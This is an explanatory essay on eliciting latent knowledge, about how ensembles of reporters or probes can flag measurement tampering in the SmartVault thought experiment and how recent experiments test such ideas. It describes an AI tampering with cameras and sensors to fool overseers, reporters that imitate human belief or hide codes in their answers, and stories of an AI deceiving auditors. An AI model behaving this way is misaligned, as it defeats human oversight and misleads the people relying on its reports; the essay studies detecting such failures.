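Wrongly reporting that the diamond is safe is much worse for the SmartVault's owner than wrongly reporting that it is gone, so the owner can use a simpler rule than a threshold on a disagreement score. One reader of the ELK report suggested in a comment training many diverse mappings between the AI's concepts and human ones, and investigating if even one indicates that the diamond is gone. Christiano broadly agreed, but noted that this works only if training has not pushed any mapping to report something scary or to differ from the others for the sake of differing. Christiano and colleagues explain why in the report's appendix on how they would approach ELK in practice.

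### One dissenter is enough

The rule approves a plan only if every reporter answers that the diamond will be safe. If one reporter is a direct translator, the rule blocks any plan that the predictor's state represents as a theft, because the direct translator reports the theft even if all the others are human simulators. Adding more human simulators never lets an unsafe plan through, though it can block safe ones. A majority vote could approve an unsafe plan, since 99 human simulators would outvote one direct translator.

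If the members are *d* and *c* from the two-bit example, the rule accepts a plan only when both *d* and *c* are true, so it also rejects a harmless plan in which the camera misses the diamond. As with unanimity in general, the ensemble doesn't need a direct translator, because different members can catch different thefts.

Having one reporter in the ensemble that is right is a much weaker requirement than identifying the honest one. The Alignment Research Center remarks in its contest results that including a single direct translator would capture most of the value. A reliable test for telling a direct translator from a human simulator would nearly solve ELK, because people could use it during training to reward the reporters that pass.

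If human simulation is much simpler than direct translation, the ensemble member least like the others is probably an unusual human simulator, not a direct translator. There are exponentially many ways to alter a human simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training region. Twenty independent quirks, each present or absent, give about a million versions, and training may be more likely to produce any one of them than a direct translator.

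Keeping only the reporters that agree with the rest of the ensemble, as some contest entries suggested, is no better. The Alignment Research Center objects that this can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators. Even then, if training favors certain human simulators, they will tend to be the majority and the most likely to be kept. With nine human simulators and one direct translator, for example, filtering for agreement removes the only reporter whose disagreement could have revealed the problem.

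### Why a minority report deserves attention

Christiano and colleagues argue for heeding the scary answer when reporters disagree. They think a reporter that does well on the labelled states but badly elsewhere is most likely doing something close to human simulation. A human simulator does not report tampering that a human would miss. So if the footage looks perfect and one reporter still reports tampering, human simulation does not explain that report, but reading the predictor's state could. They would act on the report even if every other reporter disagreed, and would likewise distrust any observation or inference that at least one reporter flags as mistaken.

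The argument depends on why the member dissents. Suppose training gave a reporter a small reward for each report of tampering on an unlabelled state. It could report tampering on every unlabelled state without doing worse on the labelled examples, and its reports would carry no information. A reward for contradicting the other members has a similar effect, since a reporter can earn it by answering "gone" wherever the others answer "safe".

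D-BAT rewards members for disagreeing with one another, and DivDis rewards them for being independent of one another. The argument for trusting a lone dissenter therefore does not apply to members trained by these methods, even if some of them happen to be right. But if the owner does not reward difference, the members may all learn the same easy feature, as the plain ensembles on Waterbirds did, so the owner needs another source of variety.

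### Varying the training recipe

Christiano and colleagues would get that variety by training reporters with different architectures, optimisation algorithms, labelled data and regularisers. Regularisers are penalties that make training prefer some reporters over others with the same training score.

One regulariser penalises computation time, in the hope that reading an answer off the predictor's state takes less time than imitating a person's reasoning. In the version that Christiano and colleagues favour, the reporter receives the random noise from which the predictor builds its state, rather than the state itself, so it needs more computation to reproduce anything the predictor computes late, such as the footage. Another regulariser penalises reporters that would also work with many other predictors. This applies to a human simulator, which works with any predictor that supplies the footage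 and the actions, but not to a direct translator, which is fitted to one predictor's internal variables.

Both penalties have known weaknesses. Pressure to save computation can produce "*d or c*". A human simulator can get around the second penalty by running a random spot check on the predictor and giving inconsistent answers if the check fails. It then appears to work with only one predictor, even though it still normally answers as a human watching the footage would.

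Christiano and colleagues suggest training reporters on labels from different people who would make different mistakes, and on a small set of extremely careful labels. Some reporters would train on cases chosen to be difficult for a human simulator. Others would train on data the predictor never saw, so that the predictor's state contains less information about what the human evaluators can detect.

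An ensemble makes it safer to experiment with these recipes. If one recipe accidentally favours the human simulator, it adds a useless reporter, but the others can still flag problems. Christiano and colleagues concede that ensuring each problem is caught by at least one reporter is not necessarily much easier than the original task. They find it plausible that the combined approach would work in simpler cases of ELK, but expect it would almost certainly fail for large predictors that learn or plan internally. They say that without ensembling they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

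### Hiding part of the predictor's state

Some of the 197 proposals submitted to ARC's contest in early 2022 try to get a direct translator into the ensemble by giving each reporter a different random subset of the predictor's activations. Some subsets might contain enough information about what caused the footage for direct translation, but too little about the footage itself for human simulation. A reporter that fits the labels using such a subset would have to read the diamond's position.

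The Alignment Research Center replies that this can fail if human simulation needs far fewer activations than direct translation. Nearly every subset that allows direct translation could then also allow human simulation, and training on those subsets may still produce the human simulator.

The size of the problem depends on how the predictor stores its information. Suppose direct translation requires 1,000 particular activations, human simulation requires 10 others, and each activation independently reaches the reporter with probability $p$. The chance that a subset allows direct translation but not human simulation is

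$$p^{1000}\,(1 - p^{10}).$$

The best choice of $p$ is about 0.999. About 37 percent of subsets then allow direct translation, but 99 percent of those also allow human simulation, so only about 1 subset in 273 allows direct translation but not human simulation. An ensemble of 1,000 reporters would probably include a few such subsets, and the one-dissenter rule needs only one good member, so the proposal might work in this case.

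Hiding random activations becomes much less practical if the predictor stores the footage in several places. With three copies of the 10 activations, a useful subset must be missing part of each copy. Even with the best $p$, only about 1 subset in 780,000 qualifies. ARC notes that cleverer patterns for hiding activations might do better than random ones, but would still be vulnerable to the same kind of counterexample.

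The activations needed for direct translation may also vary between inputs. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that stores its conclusions as a list of sentences in some internal language. A fact's position in the list might depend on the order in which the predictor derived the other facts. A reporter that always reads the same positions could then miss the sentence about the diamond. If the reporter can select which positions to read, working out what a human would believe may again take fewer activations than working out what is true.

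### Reporters that answer at random

Another group of entries rewards reporters whose answers vary. Of the two reporters, only the direct translator can give different answers for worlds with identical footage. A bonus for answers that are hard to predict, or that respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state, should therefore favour the direct translator.

The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can get the bonus by using the predictor's state as a random seed. The reporter predicts what a human would believe after watching the footage, then uses the seed to pick one possible world, with the probability the human would give it. If a person would be 99 percent sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter answers "gone" in about 1 of every 100 such states, whether or not the diamond was stolen in them. It still does well in training because people are confident about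 the labelled examples, so the random choice nearly always matches the label.

Reporters like this would make the one-dissenter rule almost useless. If 20 of them each independently reported a theft with 1 percent probability when the footage looked that good, at least one would report a theft in about 18 percent of those states. Their answers in those states would also be statistically independent, so they would pass a check for independence and be counted as a diverse ensemble.

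Some contestants tried to repair the idea by rewarding answers that help a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would do little to help a second AI with limited computing power. But a reporter could encode information about the activations in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that blocked the simplest codes, but it still expects reporters to have some freedom in how they answer when the footage doesn't settle the truth, including about whether tampering occurred. A reporter could then report tampering as part of a code, regardless of what happened to the camera.

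### Setting reporters against each other

One proposal would expose human simulators by having reporters debate each other. Each reporter learns its own causal model of how the predictor arrived at its forecast. The reporters then argue opposing positions in a zero-sum game, with rewards assigned by a human judge or a fixed rule. The hope is that direct translators will give the same answers because they read the same predictor, while human simulators will disagree because they have to invent their explanations.

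An example from Christiano and colleagues shows what an opponent could attack. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor gives this plan a 49 percent chance of tampering with the camera and a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber, so it predicts footage of a safe diamond about half the time. A person who sees the memory access but doesn't understand its effect would put both chances at 1 percent and expect such footage only about 2 percent of the time.

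The human simulator must explain all this good footage with the person's model, in which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations. It therefore gives each a probability of about 25 percent and almost rules out both happening together, whereas independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports 49 percent and 1 percent with no such conflict, at least if the two events are independent in the predictor's model. An opponent could ask the human simulator why tampering and a safe diamond should almost exclude each other.

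A human simulator can adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but several of them might do so in different ways and contradict one another. The adjustment also takes computation, which a speed penalty would count against them. This may not be enough to favor direct translation. Suppose that answering hypothetical questions, meeting objections and agreeing on a false story each multiply the computation needed for human simulation by ten, for a combined factor of 1,000. If direct translation originally needed $10^{20}$ times as much computation as human simulation, it would still need far more. The human simulators might also learn nearly identical models of human belief. Debate would then expose no contradictions between them and be no better than using a single reporter.

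A zero-sum debate also makes the one-dissenter rule unusable. Because the game rewards opposition, a dissenting answer no longer signals that something is wrong, and the judge has to decide which side is right. Questioning the reporters separately would avoid rewarding opposition. Christiano and colleagues mention a related result from complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions two powerful provers who cannot communicate. Neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other, so for a broad class of problems telling the truth is their best way to stay consistent. Two cooperating provers who can't communicate can convince the verifier of much more than two competing ones. The comparison with reporters is imperfect, though, because two human simulators can stay consistent without communicating or telling the truth, since both answer with what a person would believe.

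### A cow in a desert and a hidden theft

When two image classifiers disagree, a person can usually tell which is right by looking at the image. For example, if one classifier has learned to recognise cows and another has learned to recognise green pasture, they will disagree about a photograph of a cow in a desert. A person can label the photograph "cow" and keep the first classifier. The second stage of DivDis relies on people being able to settle disagreements this way.

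If the two heads are *d* and *c* and the disputed state is a well-hidden theft, DivDis would wrongly keep the human simulator and discard the direct translator. A person who watches the footage labels the state "diamond present", which is by definition the human simulator's answer. Unlike the cow in the photograph, the theft isn't visible in the footage, so more labels from the same footage would only repeat the error.

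Evaluators would miss less tampering if they studied the plan as well as the footage, or got help from AI assistants. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also counts a model of these assisted people as a "human simulator", and a reporter that learned such a model would leave out any tampering they still missed. Another group of contest entries proposes training the reporter on answers from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate from them to the truth. ARC replies that the reporter may instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still overlook some thefts.

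People could still settle some disagreements between reporters. A reporter that answers questions in natural language might identify the command that replaces the live camera feed with a recording, and checking that command could be much easier than finding it among thousands of others. In the memory example, the reporter's answer would help only if it also explained why a harmless-looking memory access corrupts the camera, and if people could test that explanation.

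### What the owner can do after an alarm

The owner can respond to an alarm without knowing which reporter is right, most simply by not carrying out the plan. This requires a fallback that people understand and will accept, such as keeping the doors locked. Doing nothing may also lose the diamond if a robber is already inside.

The owner can also choose a different plan. The search procedure scores many action sequences, so there may be one with a slightly lower score that no reporter flags, perhaps one simple enough for a person to follow. If every plan is flagged by at least one reporter, the owner has only the fallback.

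Physical evidence is harder to get because the reporters answer questions about a plan nobody has carried out yet, and opening the vault now would not show what the plan would do to the diamond. The owner could try the plan in a second vault with a piece of glass in place of the diamond, then send someone in to check the pedestal. If the glass were gone while the footage still showed it, the owner would have a label that no human simulator would match. But a plan that exploits a detail of the real vault might work differently in the copy, and other plans could be too dangerous to try anywhere.

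Extra sensors could also provide evidence. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* offers counterexamples to the idea that, if an AI tampers with one sensor, people could reveal it by deploying other sensors or running experiments, perhaps designed with an AI's help. One such proposal is to keep a sensor secret and look at it only after a plan has run. That check could fail if the AI's model of the vault includes the hidden sensor anyway and the AI selects plans that would satisfy a person who could see every sensor. The risk grows if developers repeatedly look at the hidden sensor while improving the system, because what they see then influences which systems they keep.

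## Tests on truth probes and on tampered measurements

Researchers have tried parts of the ensemble proposal on language models, where the members are usually probes and the question is often whether a statement is true. Some of these experiments measure the accuracy of the members' combined answer, which doesn't test whether their disagreement works as a warning. In the two-bit vault, for example, averaging *d* and *c* on a hacked camera gives 0.5. The owner can't tell from that average whether the diamond is there, but the disagreement between *d* and *c* provides the warning they need.

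### Many truth probes combined into one answer

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, combined up to 256 probes and tested them on data they expected to be difficult for truth probes. They were studying tasks that people can't label reliably, so their methods could use labels from an easier task or no labels. Truth may not be the most prominent concept in a model's activations, but they hoped it would be one of several prominent ones. An ensemble covering several concepts would then include at least one probe that tracks truth.

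The researchers used two versions of the language model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they wrote a pair of prompts, one ending with a word that affirms the claim and the other with a word that denies it. They recorded the activations at the last word and subtracted the average over prompts with the same ending, so that most of the remaining difference within a pair should come from the claim itself. A probe is a direction in the space of activations. Its truth score for a claim is how much further the affirming prompt's activations lie along that direction than the denying prompt's.

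Some ensembles consisted of random directions, and others of principal components, the directions along which the differences within pairs vary most. Each ensemble had 128 or 256 members, and its score was a weighted sum of its members' scores.

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise, which reverses its answers. The other scheme gives more weight to probes that do well at comparing numbers, an easy task with labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance.

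These ensembles differ from the ones in the proposal in two ways. Their members don't have to fit any labels, so disagreement between them would not show that the labels leave a question open. The members are also linear probes combined in a weighted sum, which is itself a linear probe, so its score doesn't show whether they agreed or partly cancelled each other out.

Consensus weighting also works against probes that disagree with the rest of the ensemble. Suppose the first probes in an ensemble track political leaning, and factual correctness is unrelated to political leaning in the data. A probe that tracks correctness then agrees with the ensemble on about half of the examples, so its answers are kept or reversed almost at random.

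### What distracted the probes

One of the tests used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. As a sycophancy cue, Canavan and colleagues included a professor's answer in the prompt, which matched one of the two solutions at random. The cue lowered the accuracy of most methods, including ones without ensembles, by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The opinion plays a role like the camera's in the SmartVault, because it indicates what somebody believes and not what is true.

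The ensembles' best result was on LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the verdicts. With a prompt about factual correctness, most methods still followed political leaning, and only the ensembles of principal components matched the verdicts better than the leaning labels. Each principal component captures a different direction of variation, so this result is consistent with the hope that truth would be among them, although Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembling only partly solves the problem.

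The methods also struggled when failures were rare. In another test, they had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that download and run malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That method, a single probe trained on the number comparisons and not on the command sequences, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Collecting more ordinary data would not have helped the other methods much, and a vault owner's recordings would probably have the same imbalance.

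Canavan and colleagues also warn that such methods can fail unnoticed, because people use them where they have no labels to check the answers. Disagreement might reveal some of these failures, but the experiments scored only the combined answers. One could test this on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion by measuring whether the probes disagree more often when the professor is wrong.

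### Confidence on questions with no factual answer

Canavan and colleagues' last test, which resembles the strawberry case, comes closer to measuring a warning. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no factual answer. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political claims in between.

Their measure, relative confidence, asks how much of the overall variation in scores comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. Let $G$ be the mathematics scores and $P$ the political scores, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. In an equal mixture of the two,

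$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

The table shows what this gives if half of the mathematics scores are +1 and half are −1.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| all 0 | 100% |
| half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| all +2 | 33% |

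The last row represents a probe that has learned to recognise which dataset a claim comes from. One of the methods without an ensemble failed this way.

Every method that used no task labels stayed below 60 percent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, 60 percent means that the political scores spread about 82 percent as widely as the mathematics scores. These methods were therefore nearly as confident about political claims that have no factual answer as about the mathematics.

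This is only indirect evidence about disagreement within the ensembles. If the members had split evenly and with equal strength on political claims, their scores would have cancelled, leaving the combined scores close to zero. But a combined score can be large even when many members dissent, and it can also be small because all the members give weak scores. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, since mathematics solutions and political claims are easy to tell apart.

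### Diamonds in a Python list

For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a small version of the SmartVault in which the truth is known. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they falsely indicate a good outcome. The announcement post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes detecting such tampering as a special case of ELK, and probably the most important and tractable one.

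Each example in the first dataset is a short computer program. It creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector changes the vault's code so that it always reports a high shine and always prints "Diamond". The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

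Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. A real positive is an example with three positive measurements and a diamond in the vault. The 5,000 trusted training examples use only simple actions, chosen so that the measurements always match the truth. The 20,000 untrusted examples also use more complex actions. Of these, 10 percent are fake positives and 40 percent are real positives. The method being tested has no labels showing which are which. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

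In the two-bit vault's terms, *d* is the presence of the diamond and *c* is the claim that all the measurements are positive. The trusted examples have *d* = *c*. The benchmark has almost no examples in which the diamond is present but a measurement misses it, so the only important unlabelled state is the fake positive, where all the measurements are positive but the diamond is absent. On the remaining states, including the fake positive, "*d and c*" matches *d*, and "*d or c*" matches *c*. The members of an ensemble will therefore disagree on a fake positive only if at least one of them computes *d* or "*d and c*" and at least one computes *c* or "*d or c*".

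The other three datasets apply the same structure to text and code. For one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditors instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditors would find from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank, and the transaction records. The "truth" about whether the profit is real is also GPT-4's judgement. In another dataset, the question is whether a text meets a certain condition, and in the last, it is whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

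Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict the measurements, then trained probes on those models. On the stories, probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones more than half the time. Their training labels were correct, but the feature they learned pointed in the wrong direction on the untrusted stories. Several probes trained this way could agree with one another and still rank the fakes higher.

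The most successful method on the stories used disagreement among the measurements. If the printed description contains "Diamond" but the hardness is wrong, someone has probably tried to tamper and failed. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, hoping that it would also recognise successful tampering. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Other researchers reran it in 2025 and got 0.985 and 0.961. The method also beat simple baselines on the text conditions, but no method beat them by much on the programs. Neither the text-condition dataset nor the program dataset contains failed attempts that leave strong evidence.

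None of the techniques in Roger and colleagues' main comparison measures disagreement among translators. Inconsistent measurements serve as extra labels for a single probe, and a careful thief whose tampering never fails would produce no inconsistent measurements.

### Disagreement on only part of the unlabelled data

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report the rerun in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains several heads on the same labels and makes them disagree on part of the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues found that the success of DivDis and D-BAT depends heavily on how often the misleading feature fails in the unlabelled data, and ACE addresses this weakness.

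Daniels and colleagues call the share of unlabelled inputs on which the relevant concepts differ the mix rate. The user of ACE supplies a lower bound on it. Each head has to fit the labelled data. For two heads, the training procedure then calculates, for every unlabelled input $x$, how probable it is that the first head answers "no" and the second "yes". It puts the $k$ inputs with the highest probability in a set $A$. A set $B$ contains the $k$ most probable inputs for the opposite pair of answers. The loss on the unlabelled data is

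$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in A}\big[-\log p_1(\text{no})-\log p_2(\text{yes})\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in B}\big[-\log p_1(\text{yes})-\log p_2(\text{no})\big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two heads' probabilities for input $x$. With 100 unlabelled inputs and a lower bound of 10 percent, $k$ is 5. Inputs outside the two sets add nothing to the loss, so the heads are free to agree there.

The procedure chooses new sets for every batch of data, and the required amount of disagreement rises gradually from zero. Small initial differences between the heads therefore grow larger. The loss also rewards confident answers, which pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" into gaps between clusters of inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in such gaps. That might not hold for a good fake diamond, because its representation could be very close to a real one's.

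Suppose the owner records 1,000 unlabelled states, half of them with a diamond. The camera hides a theft in 50, misses a diamond in another 50, and is accurate in the other 900. With a bound of 10 percent, ACE gives the pair *d* and *c* a loss of zero. D-BAT would penalise the same pair for agreeing on 900 states, and DivDis would penalise it for a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that, for two concepts, the true pair has the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the bounds don't exceed the real rates of disagreement. Under DivDis this requires the concepts to be independent on the unlabelled data, and under D-BAT it requires them to differ everywhere.

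Other pairs can also reach zero. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that, as with DivDis and D-BAT, heads may learn to disagree over unrelated features.

### How ACE compares with DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text tasks in which two concepts matched perfectly in the labelled data. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how accurately the two heads reproduced the two concepts. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best of all at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

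They also tested ordinary Waterbirds, where the labelled data include some birds on unusual backgrounds.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

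DivDis scored well below the 85.6 percent worst-group accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported, possibly because Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without labels from the new setting.

The first two rows differ little in bird accuracy, but background accuracy matters just as much for a warning, which depends on both heads. If the two heads made their errors independently, ACE's heads would disagree on about 85 percent of the pictures where bird and background conflict and on 15 percent of those where they match. For DivDis, the figures would be 69 and 31 percent. Daniels and colleagues did not measure these rates, and real errors would probably cluster in the rarer groups.

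The user still has to choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because there are no longer enough inputs on which the heads can disagree. The comparison gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderately strong one on realistic images, although Daniels and colleagues set the cut-off knowing the true rates. In the SmartVault, such a test might show how many states leave room for disagreement, but not how many involve a theft.

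### ACE on tampered measurements

Of the experiments described here, ACE's test on the diamonds and the stories comes closest to using disagreement as a warning. Daniels and colleagues gave ACE and DivDis the trusted examples with labels and the untrusted examples without measurements. Since tampering never occurs when the outcome is good, ACE had to create disagreement in only one direction. One head should follow the measurements, and the other should answer "no" where they differ. This also shows which head to use as the detector, without extra labels.

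The detector ranked fake positives against real ones, which also have positive measurements. A head that follows the measurements should output "yes" on all of them, so every "no" from the detector would be a disagreement between the heads. The detector's AUROC is therefore close to a direct measure of how well disagreement reveals tampering, although Daniels and colleagues scored one head's outputs and not the difference between the two. They suggest using the whole ensemble to estimate uncertainty but do not test this.

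Across eight random seeds, ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe for inconsistent measurements on the diamonds, where that probe reached 0.985. On the stories, ACE scored below the probe's 0.961 but clearly beat the simple baselines. ACE did not use the inconsistent measurements, so it might still work against a thief whose tampering always succeeds. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

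Daniels and colleagues used a bound of 0.1, which was favourable because about 10 percent of the untrusted examples were fake positives. If only 1 state in 1,000 involved tampering, the same bound would require disagreement on 100 times as many states as had been tampered with, and at least 99 percent of those would be harmless. To lower the bound to match, someone would have to know or estimate how rare tampering is.

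The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones, so heads can disagree even where the measurements are accurate. Daniels and colleagues mention this as a problem for future work.

### Ten probes with different weights

Training each probe on a different set of examples is simpler than rewarding disagreement. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten linear probes on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to detect toxic responses, each from its own 500 examples. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Wehner and Fritz conclude that the probes are less likely to fail together.

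That doesn't follow from the weights alone, since probes that read separate copies of the camera bit always agree. What matters is how much the activations vary along the directions in which the weights differ. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

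The correlation between two probes' scores equals the probes' cosine similarity if the activations vary equally in all directions. For example, two probes might have a cosine similarity of 0.25, with one shared direction and one private direction each. If the activations vary ten times as much along the shared direction as along the private ones, the correlation between the scores is 0.97. If the scores also follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, the probes would give different answers only about 8 percent of the time.

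Disagreement may or may not rise on new inputs. If the activations start to vary as much along the private directions as along the shared one, the correlation between the probes' scores falls to 0.25 and the probes disagree about 42 percent of the time. That would be a useful warning, or a false alarm if the change is harmless. But if the new inputs move the activations along the shared direction, every probe's score changes by the same amount. For example, if that direction partly represents swearing, all the probes would be more likely to label friendly swearing as toxic.

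The ten toxicity probes seem to have learned partly the same direction. Every pair has a cosine similarity between 0.17 and 0.33, far more than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. If the pairs average 0.25, each probe has a similarity of about 0.57 with the average of all ten. Some of the remaining difference comes from the small samples, because the penalty on large weights keeps each probe's direction within the space spanned by its own 500 training examples, which differ from probe to probe.

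Wehner and Fritz's accuracy figures also suggest that the probes' answers are more alike than their weights. After ordinary fine-tuning of the model on toxic comments, one group of probes had an average AUROC of 0.974 and a separately trained group had 0.957. If we take one probe from each group and show them a toxic and a harmless response, both must therefore rank the toxic one higher at least 93 percent of the time, on average. These figures come from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

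They used the ten probes to train the language model away from toxic responses, either averaging the probes' probabilities or using one probe at a time. They did not measure how often the probes' answers differ on new inputs, so their results provide little evidence about whether disagreement works as a warning.

### Language models with a known false belief

A more direct test would need a model whose internal state contains both the truth and somebody's mistaken belief, with both known to the experimenter. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Bob's errors follow a rule, so the experimenter knows both the correct answer and Bob's answer to every question. A probe that reports the correct answer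 behaves like the direct translator, and one that reports Bob's answer behaves like the human simulator.

Single linear probes usually recovered these models' latent knowledge regardless of the answers the models gave, especially in the middle layers. The best type compared activations for pairs of opposite answers, much like Canavan and colleagues' probes. It recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training data. For example, if the AUROC were 1.0 in truthful contexts and 0.5 in untruthful ones, recovering 89 percent of the gap would mean reaching 0.945.

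To test an ensemble, one could train the probes only on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, including prompts with his name. The labels would then fit both the truth and Bob's belief, as they do in the SmartVault. One could then count how often the probes disagree on the remaining questions, where the truth and Bob's belief differ. The rate of disagreement on new questions that Bob gets right would be the false-alarm rate. Some of these new questions should be harder or on unfamiliar subjects, to check whether novelty, rather than Bob's mistakes, causes the disagreement.

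An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal computation, is an alternative to an ensemble. Mallen and colleagues report that one flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Since the errors occur only when "Bob" is in the prompt, a detector that merely recognised the name could also score highly. Testing an anomaly detector or an ensemble on prompts where Bob is named but correct would help to show whether it detects untruthful behaviour or only the name.

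## Why all translators can be wrong together

Suppose the SmartVault's ensemble consists of *c* and "*d or c*". When a harmless camera fault hides a diamond that is still in place, *c* outputs "no" and "*d or c*" outputs "yes", so the alarm sounds. When a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera, both output "yes", so the alarm does not sound.

A score that depends only on where the members differ cannot distinguish an ensemble that misses the theft from one that reports it. The pair *d* and "*d and c*" also disagrees about the missed diamond and agrees about the hacked camera, but in the hacked-camera case both members correctly answer "no".

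Investigating the alarms would not help either. If an inspector opens the vault during a camera fault and finds the diamond, the new label rules out *c*. That leaves only "*d or c*", which is still wrong when the camera is hacked, and no other translator remains to disagree with it.

Shared failures like this one can come from the labels, the training procedure, the predictor's state or the concept itself, and they may become more common as models grow.

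### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose five translators are each wrong on 10 percent of states. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on $0.1^5$ of states, or one in 100,000. But suppose half of each translator's errors come from one common cause, such as a camera trick that fools all of them. The trick occurs on 5 percent of states, so all five are wrong at least 5 percent of the time, about 5,000 times as often. With a hundred translators, the figure would still be at least 5 percent.

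The same limit applies to averages. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ errors has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the second term, but the variance of the average never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. In the example with the common cause, the correlation is about 0.47 if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 58 percent of a single member's, and no number of members can reduce it below 47 percent. Two members with independent errors would reduce it to 50 percent.

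Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that members do not share. If the errors of $k$ members have the same mean, variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the expected variance of the members' answers around their own average is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/k)$. An ensemble with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0$ therefore shows as much disagreement as one of the same size with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. With many members, the variance of the average falls almost to 0 in the first ensemble but stays near 9 in the second.

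### Mistakes in the labels

If people label well-hidden thefts "diamond present", training pushes every translator that learns from those labels toward the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong because a hacked camera fooled the labellers, and each translator gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99. The human simulator matches every label, so its average cross-entropy loss is about 0.010. The direct translator contradicts the 20 wrong labels, which nearly doubles its loss to about 0.019. Changing the random seed or architecture does not change which translator fits the labels better. Random labelling errors do less harm because the human simulator cannot predict them either.

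In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. The first is to penalise the reporter only when people judge its answer unambiguously worse than an alternative, rather than train it to predict exactly what a person would answer. The reporter could then differ from people without penalty on questions where they are unsure.

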